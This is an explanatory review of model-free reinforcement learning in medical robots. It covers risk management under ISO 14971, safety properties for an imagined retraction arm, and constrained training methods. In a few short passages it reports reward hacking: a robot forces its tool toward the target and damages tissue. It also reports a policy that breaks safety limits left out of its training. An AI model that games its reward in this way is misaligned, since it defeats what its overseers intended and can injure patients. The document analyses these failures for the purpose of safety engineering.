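# Safety guarantees and their limits for model-free reinforcement learning in medical robotics

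## Medical robots that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, gets a numerical score for the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score well. Over the past decade, research groups have applied it to medical robots, including arms that cut, stitch or hold tissue, machines that push guidewires through blood vessels, camera holders, powered prostheses and exoskeletons. Most robots now in operating theatres instead copy the movements a surgeon makes with a set of handles, or run a sequence that engineers programmed and a surgeon approved. An engineer can read such a program line by line. Reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network, a long list of numbers that no person wrote, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the arm will ever press on an artery. A claim that the robot is safe has to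 rest on other evidence, which varies considerably in strength.

### States, actions, rewards

Take a robot arm that holds a flap of tissue aside so that a surgeon can work underneath, a task surgeons call retraction. A blood vessel runs close by. The arm takes 20 decisions a second for five minutes, which makes 6,000 decisions. (This is an imaginary case with made-up numbers, there to give the arithmetic something to work on.)

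The *state* of the arm and its surroundings at each decision includes the joint angles, the position of the tool tip, the pull on the tissue, the shape of the flap, and the location of the vessel. The sensors measure only part of this state. A vessel under a layer of fat, for example, belongs to the state whether or not the camera shows it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review by Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), describes a trade-off in what developers feed to the network. With raw camera images, developers don't have to choose measurements, but performance suffers when the scene looks different from the training scenes. A short list of joint angles and distances transfers to real hardware more easily, provided the geometric model of the arm is accurate.

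The *action* is the command that follows, here a small movement of the tool tip. The *reward* is the score for that step. A developer might give one point for every step with the surgeon's target in view, subtract a little for pulling hard, and subtract a lot for coming within 2 mm of the vessel. An *episode* is one run of the task, from grasp to release. The *policy* is the learned function that maps what the robot senses to its next action. The *controller* is the policy together with the software that turns its outputs into motion.

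Training looks for the policy that earns the most on average. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, so the quantity they maximise is the average, over many episodes, of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and γ a number slightly below 1. With the common choice of 0.99, and 20 decisions a second, a penalty that arrives ten seconds after the action that caused it counts for about 13% of its face value. After thirty seconds it counts for about 0.2%. A slow tear that began with a bad grip would hardly register.

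The reward is also only a proxy for what the surgeon wants. Shahid and colleagues describe *reward hacking*, in which a robot learns to earn a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In one of their examples, the robot jerks the tool toward its target with high force, which earns reward for getting closer but damages tissue on the way.

### Learning without a model

Model-free reinforcement learning is training by trial and error from rewards, without building or using a model that predicts what each action will do. Two algorithms appear often in surgical work. Proximal policy optimisation runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, identifies which actions led to more reward than expected, and makes those actions more likely, while limiting how much each update changes the policy. Soft actor–critic trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the total reward that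 will follow a given action in a given state. It then adjusts the policy to favour actions with high estimates, with a bonus for varied behaviour.

Neither algorithm predicts where the tissue will move. The critic comes closest, but it outputs a single number, which can be the same for a slightly poor view and a small chance of a torn vessel. A model-based method uses a function that predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and can test actions with that function before the robot takes them.

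Soft tissue is the usual reason for doing without such a function. Renedo-Alonso, Sánchez-Margallo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* that reinforcement learning needs no explicit analytical model of the system, which makes it attractive where engineers struggle to describe tissue properties and the contact between tool and tissue. Living tissue is stiffer in one direction than another, its stiffness changes with blood flow, and its properties vary between patients. Shahid and colleagues roughly estimate that model-free methods account for 60–70% of surgical reinforcement learning and model-based methods for less than 5%.

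Model-free reinforcement learning still depends in practice on equations for tissue. Developers cannot let an untrained arm practise on patients, so they do nearly all the training in a simulator, which needs these equations. Fast simulators run thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor by using simplified physics. Shahid and colleagues judge that such physics reproduces the look of retraction but not bleeding or the mechanics of living, perfused tissue. The training algorithm does not use the simulator's equations directly, so the method still counts as model-free. But the policy adapts to them, and their errors contribute to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on the real robot and tissue.

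Developers who use a model-free policy give up a safety check. With a model, software can predict where the tool and the flap will be half a second after a proposed pull, and block the pull if either would be too close to the vessel. A model-free policy chooses the pull without predicting its result. To restore the check, developers have to add a separate component that predicts something about the tissue, and the check is only as good as that prediction.

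It is hard to tell from so few attempts whether surgical robots would do better with learned models. Barnoy and colleagues (2022) fitted a fast simulator to sensor data from a magnetically steered needle, and a policy that used it was more accurate on the real device than one from an ordinary simulator. Shahid and colleagues give the improvement as 3 mm to 1 mm in one passage and 31 mm to 6 mm in another, so it is more certain that accuracy improved than by how much.

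*Imitation learning* differs from reinforcement learning in that it uses no reward. The network learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations, typically by surgeons. It learns quickly but becomes unreliable in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The distinction matters because one of the most striking recent results came from imitation learning. Kim and colleagues (2025) built a system, SRT-H, that carried out the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal on eight pig specimens outside the body, succeeding on all eight without human intervention. Shahid and colleagues warn readers not to count it as reinforcement learning, but later in the same review they cite it as a sign of how ready "hierarchical RL architectures" are.

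### How close the evidence comes to patients

Shahid and colleagues screened records from nine sources and sorted the work by the most realistic setting in which anyone had tested it.

| Setting | Estimated share of studies |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 65–70% |
| Phantoms and other bench models | 15–18% |
| Varied laboratory tests, including animal tissue outside the body | 8–12% |
| Live animals | 3–5% |
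| Clinical use in people | under 2% |

These percentages are the reviewers' qualitative estimates, not a count. The review gives 220 as both the number of included studies and the total number of references, which include guidelines and regulations, so it probably covers fewer than 220 studies. The last row could mislead because the device it names, a water-jet system for the prostate, does not use reinforcement learning. Shahid and colleagues know of no case in which a reinforcement-learning policy has operated autonomously in a living person.

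Most of the literature covers surgical subtasks. Scheikl and colleagues (2022) trained a tissue retraction policy on simulated camera images, used a second network to translate between simulated and real images, and transferred the policy to a physical research robot without further training. It succeeded every time in simulation but only about half the time on the robot. Shahid and colleagues list this study under bench models in one table and under more varied laboratory tests in another, which shows that the boundary between these categories is unclear. Ou and Tavakoli (2023) had a robot move a point inside soft tissue to a target, and the success rate fell from nearly 100% in simulation to about 73% on hardware. Haiderbhai and colleagues (2025) reached 90–97.5% on a real robot, but the task was cutting rope and suture, which deform in simpler ways than an organ. Long and colleagues (2025)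 demonstrated several laparoscopic tasks in live animals with a system that combines reinforcement learning with other methods.

None of these percentages measures safety. A run counts as a failure whether the arm fails to lift the flap or tears it, and a run can count as a success even if the arm pulled too hard throughout. Renedo-Alonso and colleagues mention that when Thananjeyan and colleagues moved a cutting policy from a tissue simulator to a real robot, some runs ended in entanglement and unwanted deformation, details that a success rate would not show.

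Catheters and guidewires look like an easier case. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that imaging can map the vessel network in advance, the basic motions are only pushing, pulling and twisting, and the operator relies on X-ray images and hardly on touch. In one test by Yao and colleagues (2025), a guidewire policy reached its target in 90% of simulated runs and all physical ones. Physical results are not usually better than simulated ones, and this one concerns a single target. Clinical practice is a long way behind. Yang and colleagues describe existing vascular robots as often no more than remote-controlled versions of ordinary catheters, and robotic clot removal in the brain as less advanced than robotic work on the coronary arteries.

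A developer can limit an endoscope policy to very few decisions. Renedo-Alonso and colleagues mounted a laparoscope, the rigid camera used in keyhole surgery, on a seven-jointed arm in a mock operating room. Their policy controls only the swing of the elbow, so that the arm leans away when a surgeon or nurse comes near, without moving the camera. The policy learned this on the real arm, and the team left safety validation for later work. Researchers have already let some controllers for powered prostheses and exoskeletons learn on human wearers, but those devices sit outside the body, and the experience carries over poorly to an instrument next to an artery.

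Shahid and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 3% of applied studies used explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation designed for regulators. Their tables show higher shares for some of these methods, up to 10% for constrained training, but by any of their figures, most published controllers were built and tested to succeed at a task.

### Levels of autonomy and the robots in use

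Researchers grade surgical robots by autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. The underlying idea comes from IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that, under this approach, autonomy depends on who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. A Level 0 robot has no autonomy. At Level 1, the surgeon does all four while the robot steadies the hand or holds a boundary. A Level 2 robot carries out a set task after the surgeon has fixed the parameters. A Level 3 robot draws up a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews before the robot executes it. Level 4 covers procedures of many steps with partial human oversight, and Level 5 covers a whole operation with no surgeon involved.

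In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied such a scale to the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to December 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3, and none higher. The three at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. In *Surgery 4.0*, however, robotic bone milling counts as Level 4, although there too the surgeon approves the plan and watches, so a robot's level is hard to interpret without knowing which scale was used.

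The scale fits learned controllers poorly. The retraction arm's narrow task would place it at Level 2, but *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* describes Level 2 robots as unable to adapt on their own, and the arm is designed to adjust to the tissue 20 times a second. The levels also don't measure danger. Lee and colleagues say that risk depends on the procedure, and a Level 2 arm beside an artery can do more harm than a Level 3 machine that harvests hair.

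No authorised surgical robot is known to run a policy that came from reinforcement learning. Shahid and colleagues state that no system derived from it has FDA clearance for autonomous execution. Lee and colleagues found machine learning of any kind in the FDA submissions of only two robots, where it helped with tasks such as aligning the robot to the patient, moving the camera and taking measurements. The public record may be incomplete, because manufacturers of three more robots advertised machine learning that the FDA summaries did not mention. Both findings cover only surgical robots in the United States, not prostheses, exoskeletons or approvals elsewhere.

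### The ARPA-H awards of August 2026

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding robots with much higher levels of autonomy. It has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to seven teams in its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme. The main target is thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a catheter through the arteries to the brain and removes the clot that is causing a stroke. According to ARPA-H, only about 12% of the people who need the procedure get it, and half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced care centre. The agency wants robots that can do parts of the intervention, or all of it, without direct human input.

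ARPA-H names reinforcement learning for only one of the seven teams, Siemens Healthineers, which will run it in parallel with physics-based navigation. The agency does not say whether the learning is model-free. The Siemens award is worth up to $31.1 million, and the system is under development and not for sale (Hodson, 2026). Philips will use imitation learning. ARPA-H names no learning method for Magnendo's magnetically steered guidewire, the soft robot from the University of California, San Diego, or the two teams building microrobots. The seventh team, the software company Kitware, has up to $17.5 million to build a virtual testbed for evaluating the stroke robots before clinical studies (Kitware, 2026).

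The San Diego team has moved furthest from the idea of training a robot surgeon. Elliot Hawkes, a mechanical engineer who works with the team, explains in The Current's *Brain Surgery by Autonomous Robot?* (2026) that five years seemed too short to train a robot to do safely what surgeons take years to learn. A stiff tool can puncture a vessel if the software steers it wrongly, so his group is building a soft device that grows through the vessel like a vine, in the hope of making a robot that "can't hurt you". This is still only an aim, but the approach is sound because safety depends much less on the steering software when the tool is too soft to pierce an artery.

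The teams and the agency describe the goal somewhat differently. Philips intends its technology to work under expert clinical supervision, according to IO+'s *Philips wins up to $33.7M US grant for robotic stroke care* (2026), while ARPA-H speaks of fully autonomous interventions. The agency's milestones are more modest and do not require treating a living patient. At 24 months the teams must show autonomous capabilities in a benchtop or biological model, and at 60 months they must show whole interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers.

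### Four kinds of evidence

Developers use the word "safe" for results of very different strength, and the retraction arm can serve to separate them.

An *empirical test* is a set of trials and their observed results, such as 100 runs on a phantom in which the tool never touched the vessel. It does not include any conclusions about other cases.

A *statistical bound* is an upper limit on a failure rate, inferred with stated confidence from trials sampled from stated conditions. For example, if those 100 runs were independent, they support 95% confidence that the arm touches the vessel in fewer than about 3% of runs on phantoms of that kind.

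A *formal guarantee* is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions. The property might be that the tool tip never comes within 2 mm of the vessel, and the assumptions might include where the vessel is.

*Safety assurance* is justified confidence that the risk to patients is acceptable, and it draws on proofs, tests, design measures and monitoring together.

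## Turning patient hazards into statements that can be checked

The claim "the arm is safe" is too vague to prove, test or bound because it doesn't specify which injury, how often or in which patients. Medical device makers turn concerns about patients into statements they can check by using risk management, for which the main standard is ISO 14971.

### From hazard to harm

*Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (International Organization for Standardization, 2019) defines four terms. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The organization confirmed the standard in March 2025, so the 2019 text still applies.

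Manufacturers often split the probability of harm into two factors:

P = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P₂ the probability that it then leads to harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), an identical adoption of ISO's own guidance, works through the case of a live wire under a cover. The insulation cracks with probability 0.01 and falls off with probability 0.1. The user switches the device on with probability 0.1 and removes the cover with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, P₁ is their product, 1 in 100,000. The user then touches the wire and dies with probability 0.001, so the risk of death is 1 in 100 million. A burn is ten times as likely, and gets its own entry because its severity differs.

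For the retraction arm, one hazard is the moving tool tip. If the flap slips in the grip and the surgeon's target disappears from view, the policy pushes the tip deeper to lift the flap again. The tip is then right beside the vessel, which is the hazardous situation, and the harm is a tear in the vessel. On the guidance's five-level example scale, a tear that needs surgical repair counts as "serious", the middle level, and a fatal bleed counts as "catastrophic".

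P₁ is harder to estimate for a neural network than for a wire. A worn part fails at random, at a rate engineers can often measure. Software has what the guidance calls systematic faults, which stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs arises and cause a failure whenever it does. A trained policy's mistakes fit that description, because the same input produces the same bad action and chance enters mainly through which patient the robot treats. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists software failure among the probabilities that are difficult to estimate. When manufacturers can't estimate a probability at all, they should judge the risk by severity alone. Sometimes they can at least use a statistical bound to show that the probability is no higher than some value.

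### The order of risk controls

The guidance ranks the ways to reduce a risk by how well they generally work. Manufacturers should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information for users, such as warnings and training. One of its examples is a ventilator whose software could fail and force too much air into a patient. The best control is a blower that cannot produce a dangerous pressure. The next best is a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, and the least preferred is an instruction to use only the manufacturer's breathing hose.

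All three could be applied to the retraction arm. A weak motor, or a grip that slips before the tissue tears, would limit the pull whatever the network commanded. An *action filter*, which checks each of the policy's actions and changes or blocks those it classifies as unsafe, is a protective measure. A warning not to use the arm on patients with scarring from earlier surgery is information. Most research on safe reinforcement learning concerns the software, but a developer who follows this order would consider the motor and the grip first.

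A control can also create a new risk. A grip that slips easily will sometimes drop the flap while the surgeon is cutting underneath. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* points out that small risks also add up. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to judge all the remaining risks together, even when each is acceptable alone.

### Three properties for the retraction arm

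A *safety property* is a precise statement of what must never happen. The hazards of the retraction arm suggest three (again with invented numbers):

- **Distance:** the tool tip never comes within 2 mm of the vessel wall.
- **Force:** the arm never pulls on the flap with more than 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200 g object.
- **Speed:** the tool tip never moves faster than 20 mm per second.

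The distance property addresses tears from contact with the vessel, and the force property addresses tears from pulling. The speed property makes any contact gentler and gives the surgeon time to react.

The speed limit also helps to enforce the distance limit. At 20 decisions a second, the tip can travel 1 mm between decisions. Software that checks the distance only at each decision must therefore keep the tip 3 mm away at each check to guarantee that it always stays at least 2 mm away. If the camera image is a tenth of a second old, the tip may have moved another 2 mm since, so the required distance grows to 5 mm. These figures assume that the vessel stays still, but the patient's breathing moves it.

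No one can check the force property until the developer says whether the limit applies at the motor or at the tissue, because a sensor at the motor also picks up friction where the instrument passes through the skin.

Developers should settle such numbers early. In June, ISO (2026) published a companion specification for medical devices that use machine learning. In the final draft, ISO kept the existing risk process and advised manufacturers to set the device's acceptance criteria at the start, because test results could otherwise influence the choice. ISO also separated these criteria from those for acceptable risk, so a policy can meet its target for keeping the surgeon's view clear and still pose an unacceptable risk.

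### What a claim can promise

A developer can make several different claims about the same property. Let sₜ be the state at decision t, U the set of unsafe states, in which the arm violates the property, and C the set of covered cases, meaning the patients and situations the claim applies to.

| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| No violation in any covered case | for every case in C and every t from 1 to 6,000, sₜ is not in U |
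| Violation probability per procedure below p | Pr(sₜ is in U for at least one t) < p |
| Average cost below d | E[c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(s₆₀₀₀)] < d |
| k failures in n trials | in k of n recorded runs, sₜ was in U at least once |

Pr stands for probability and E for the average over many runs. The cost c is a penalty assigned at each step, for example 1 when the tip is within 2 mm of the vessel and 0 otherwise.

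The average-cost claim is the usual one in constrained training, and it is easy to mistake for a limit on accidents. Suppose two arms both average a cost of 6 per run. The first spends six decisions, or 0.3 seconds, too close to the vessel in every run. The second stays clear in 999 runs out of 1,000 and spends all 6,000 decisions of the remaining run too close. Their violation probabilities are 100% and 0.1%, although their average costs are equal. Which arm is more dangerous depends on what happens during the first arm's 0.3 seconds near the vessel.

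A system can meet a limit on the overall probability of a violation while some patients face a much higher risk. If one patient in 1,000 has a vessel in an unusual place and the arm hits it every time, the overall probability is 0.1%, but for that patient it is 100%. A guarantee that the risk is below p for every patient is much stronger than a guarantee that it is below p when averaged across patients, so a developer needs to say which one they mean.

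The claim of no violation rules out both problems only inside C, the set of covered cases. If one patient in 100 falls outside C, the arm could injure every one of those patients and the claim would still be true. The size of C therefore matters as much as the proof, and a developer can make the proof easier by shrinking C without saying so.

A low failure count can be due to luck. A robotic arm that violates a safety property in 0.6% of procedures would still complete 100 independent procedures without a violation about 55% of the time. The number of trials needed to check a given failure rate has to be worked out statistically.

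### From one decision to one procedure

A risk per decision can look tiny. Suppose the retraction arm has a one in a million chance of breaking a property at each decision. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one violation in a procedure would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.598%

or about one procedure in 167. Without independence, 0.6% is still the upper limit, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

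The true share of procedures with a violation can be much lower, because violations tend to cluster. A tip that strays too close may stay there for a second, or 20 decisions. If one decision in a million is a violation but violations always come in runs of 20, only about 0.03% of procedures contain one. A developer who wants to use the lower figure has to show that violations do cluster.

A per-decision limit on the probability of a violation would have to be below one in 60 million to guarantee, by itself, a probability below 0.01% per procedure.

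ISO's guidance allows manufacturers to count harm per use, per device, per hour of use or across a population, and the choice can change how a risk is rated. In its five-level example, a probability of one in a million is "remote", the second-lowest level, while one in 1,000 or higher is "frequent". The risk from the same robotic arm could therefore be "remote" per decision but "frequent" per procedure. The rate per procedure is the one that matters, because the patient is exposed to every decision the arm makes during the procedure.

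Surgeons' own statistics can be similarly misleading, because the same injuries produce a lower rate when each operation counts as several opportunities for error. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of keyhole gallbladder removal, cites a calculation by Sedlack that converts one major bile duct injury in 1,500 operations to 95 defects per million opportunities. One in 1,500 is about 667 per million operations, so the calculation seems to assume about seven opportunities for error in each operation.

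### Where the properties miss the harm

The distance property is about the real vessel, but the software only has an estimate of where the vessel is. A correct proof that the tip stays 2 mm from the *estimated* vessel therefore does not rule out the tip going through the real one. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 3 mm, the developer can add 3 mm to the margin. There is no such limit on the error for a vessel under fat that appears on no scan. The arm also moves the anatomy when it pulls, so a map made before the operation becomes less accurate as the work goes on.

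A limit on tool position cannot distinguish gentle traction from forceful traction, because tissue stiffness varies between patients. If one patient's flap resists with 0.1 newtons per millimetre of stretch and another's with 0.3, a 20 mm pull takes 2 newtons in the first patient and 6 in the second, even though the tool is in the same place. A force limit can distinguish the two, but it doesn't account for how widely the grip spreads the force. A 2-newton pull may be harmless through a broad grip but tear the tissue through a narrow one.

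Some damage shows up only after the robot has finished. Tissue that a retractor has deprived of blood can look healthy on release and die later. *Relationship between surgical volume and outcomes in elective and acute cholecystectomy*, a nationwide study of gallbladder removal, reports that bile leakage was diagnosed after the operation in 1.1% of planned cases and 1.6% of acute ones. A record that ended with the operation would miss these diagnoses, though they are not evidence about retraction. A developer could limit how long the arm pulls as well as how hard, but choosing the time limit would take experiments that follow the tissue for days.

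Stopping can also hurt the patient. If the arm freezes, it keeps pulling, and if it lets go, the flap may fall across the surgeon's scissors. ISO's guidance counts loss of function as a hazard, such as when a pacemaker's battery runs out. An arm that never moves would satisfy all three properties but be useless, so the developer also needs a requirement for the task, such as keeping the target in view for 95% of the run. This requirement can conflict with the force limit during a sudden bleed, because the surgeon may need a harder pull than the limit allows.

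The properties cover the harm from not treating a patient even less well. A stroke patient hours from a specialist may do better with an imperfect robot than with none. If a risk remains too high and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer weigh it against the medical benefit, but not against commercial advantage. The standard does not cover the decision to use a device in a particular procedure, which can depend on a doctor's knowledge of the patient and on the patient's wishes.

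All of these cases fit one equation:

Pr(harm) = Pr(harm with a violation) + Pr(harm without a violation)

A proof that the arm never breaks a safety property rules out the injuries caused by breaking it, in the cases the proof covers, but not the injuries that happen while the property holds. Suppose the arm tore a vessel by contact in one run in 1,000 and tore tissue by pulling in four runs in 1,000. A proof that the arm always keeps its distance from the vessel, even if it covered every case, would prevent only one injury in five.

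In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to lift fat away from a kidney tumour. Their safety properties limit the tool's position to keep it away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine. They assume that scans have already located the organs, and they ignore contact with soft tissue near the target. The network receives the gripper's state, the positions of the tool and its target, and the distance between them. It receives no force measurement, so a proof about the network alone cannot limit how hard the robot pulls.

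The "violation rate" for a limit is the share of the network's possible inputs for which it would output a forbidden move. With penalties for leaving the safe workspace, the average rate across the limits fell from 27% to about 3%, but the rate for the limit on the side of the spine was still 24.4%. The violation rate is not necessarily an upper bound on the probability of a violation, although Pore and colleagues call it one. A robot could spend most of its time in the 3% of inputs that lead to forbidden moves, though this rarely happened in their 1,000 simulated runs.

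Experiments by Pore and colleagues also suggest that training a policy with only some safety limits can make it violate the others more often. One such policy never violated the sideways limits included in its training, but its violation rate for an upper limit left out of training was 100%, compared with 29.8% for a policy trained with no limits. Pore and colleagues suspect that the policy compensated for one restriction by breaking another, but they did not establish the cause. If the same happened with force, a penalty for approaching the vessel could teach an arm to pull harder from further away.

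### Complication rates as reference points

ISO 14971, which is separate from the legal requirements, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but gives no numerical limit. Manufacturers can start from complication rates in existing surgery when choosing one.

*Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) used records of 737,908 gallbladder removals in hospital inpatients aged 66 to 99 on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It counted bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair within a year. In the data set aside for the comparison, the rate was 0.23% after ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.72% after surgeon-controlled robotic surgery. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the robots caused the difference, and surgeons still learning to use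 them may explain part of it. The difference remained among patients of similar risk. Within the robotic group, the rate rose from 0.47% in low-risk patients to 1.03% in high-risk ones, so even one type of operation has no single reference rate.

The definition of an injury matters even more. The meta-analysis *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* includes a British study that counted only injuries needing reconstruction and found a rate of 0.09%. A New Zealand study of 183 patients who had already had stones cleared from the bile duct found a rate of 3.28%. A developer who could choose between such figures could make almost any robot look acceptable.

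Injuries to blood vessels are closer to the retraction arm's main hazard. *Bleeding complications in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a 2010 review, lists large single-hospital series of keyhole gallbladder removals. Seven of them total 21,369 operations with three major vascular injuries, or about 0.014%. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* gives a vascular injury rate of about 1–2% for robotic prostate removal, with a disproportionate share of the injuries in a surgeon's first 50 cases. The prostate rate is far higher partly because the operation is different and the count is not limited to major injuries.

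The retraction arm's 0.6% is the probability of breaking a property, so it cannot be compared directly with the published injury rates. For the distance property, if every approach within 2 mm tore a major vessel, the arm would cause such injuries at about 40 times the gallbladder rate. If one approach in 100 did, the arm's rate would be 0.006%, less than half the gallbladder rate. These two cases differ in P₂, the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm, which a developer has to estimate from experiments on tissue.

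The published injury rates cover whole operations, but the arm works for only five minutes of each. They also don't separate injuries caused by retraction from other injuries. The fairest comparison would be with the human assistant who would otherwise hold the flap.

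## Training under safety constraints

Ordinary reinforcement learning only maximises reward. Constrained training also scores unsafe behaviour, and seeks the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the average score under a limit. This lets developers set a tolerable rate of harm before training starts. But because the limit applies to an average, individual runs can exceed it, and the theorems behind it describe idealised algorithms that neural network implementations only approximate.

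### The constrained problem

Researchers usually describe trial-and-error learning as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to solve is

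maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J(π) its average discounted reward, d the limit, and J_C(π) its average discounted cost:

J_C(π) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

Suppose the cost is 1 when the retraction arm injures the patient and 0 otherwise, the limit is 0.01 injuries per procedure, and γ is 1, so that late injuries count as much as early ones. A policy that causes ten injuries in 1,000 procedures meets this limit. Training will often push the policy up to the limit, because working closer to the vessel may give the surgeon a better view and so earn more reward. In the simpler simulated tasks of Achiam and colleagues, the average cost settled almost exactly at the limit. A developer who sets this limit should therefore expect injuries at about that rate.

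Discounting makes the limit much looser. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury at step 1,000, which the arm reaches after 50 seconds, has a weight of about 0.00004. If the arm injured every patient at that step, its discounted cost would be far below the limit of 0.01. The arm could injure every patient once at any time after the first 23 seconds and still meet the limit. A discount factor of 0.9999 would give an injury at the last of the 6,000 decisions a weight of about 0.55, but it also weakens some of the theorems.

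The definition also assumes that the policy receives the full state, which the arm's sensors don't supply.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest way to account for injuries is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one and run an ordinary algorithm. The size of the penalty determines how much extra performance outweighs an injury. Say the arm earns one point for each decision with the target in view and loses 10,000 points for an injury. A riskier pull that keeps the target in view for another 5% of the procedure earns 300 points. If we ignore discounting, training will favor the riskier pull as long as it adds fewer than three injuries per 100 procedures. Lowering that threshold to one injury per 10,000 procedures would require a penalty of 3 million points, and the highest-scoring policy might then be one that never touches the flap.

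This is an example of *reward misspecification*, in which the reward ranks behaviours differently from the person who wrote it. No surgeon would accept three injuries per 100 patients for a slightly better view, but with a penalty of 10,000 points, that trade earns a higher reward. A perfect training algorithm would not help, because the problem it solves does not include the cost limit.

The right penalty is also hard to find. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it ignored the zone and committed a very large number of violations, while with a coefficient of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tuned the penalty separately for six simulated tasks, and the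 best values ranged from 20 to 3,000. They found this simple method surprisingly effective, but a developer can only tune it this way by letting the robot fail many times.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, estimates their average cost, and updates the penalty, which mathematicians call the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(estimated cost − d))

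Here λ is the multiplier and α is a step size. The algorithm then improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and repeats. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it, so the algorithm finds λ from the limit the developer chooses.

Mathematicians have proved that methods of this type converge to policies that meet the limit. The proofs typically apply to training that continues indefinitely, with step sizes that shrink at suitable rates. As Achiam and colleagues point out, they don't guarantee that the policies produced along the way meet the limit. Because a developer has to stop training at some point, this includes the final policy.

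The estimated injury rate is also noisy when injuries are rare. A policy that injures 2% of patients, twice the limit, will injure nobody in about 13% of batches of 100 procedures. After those batches, the multiplier will fall even though the policy is too dangerous.

The multiplier can also adjust too slowly as the policy changes. In one simulation by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training. Its constraint cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting with a very high multiplier kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward.

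For serious injuries, a developer would want the cost limit to be at or near zero. With a limit of zero, the multiplier can only rise or stay where it is, because costs are never negative. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) note in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* that standard Lagrangian methods can become numerically unstable as the limit approaches zero.

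### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation to keep every policy within the cost limit, or close to it, throughout training. But nobody can measure a policy's cost before it runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the algorithm usually uses recorded runs from the current policy alone to estimate how a slightly different policy would perform. The estimate matches the true value at the current policy and becomes less reliable as the new policy differs more from it.

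At each update, the algorithm therefore looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet two conditions: the estimated cost is within the limit, and the new policy differs from the old one by no more than a set amount, δ. Achiam and colleagues proved that if the algorithm solves this problem exactly, the cost of the new policy satisfies

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

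where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one.

With δ at 0.01 (a value chosen for illustration) and γ at 0.99, the second term equals about 1,400ε. An arm that injures each patient at most once cannot have a cost above 1, so once ε exceeds about 0.0007, the bound is above 1 and rules out nothing. Keeping the second term below 0.01 would require an ε below about 0.000007. Raising γ to 0.9999, so that late injuries count, makes the term about 10,000 times larger for the same ε.

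Achiam and colleagues also derived a more cautious update that never exceeds the limit, provided that the first policy is within it, but they abandoned it because the steps would be too small to be practical. For neural networks, they used a further approximation that replaces the reward and the cost with linear estimates, calculates them from sampled runs, and checks the result against those same samples. If a bad step takes the policy over the limit, the software makes updates aimed only at reducing cost until the policy is back within it.

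The approximation worked fairly well in simulation. Achiam and colleagues tested a moving point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, with five or ten training runs per task, and the algorithm kept costs near the limit more consistently than a Lagrangian method. Adding a cost for states likely to lead to danger helped further.

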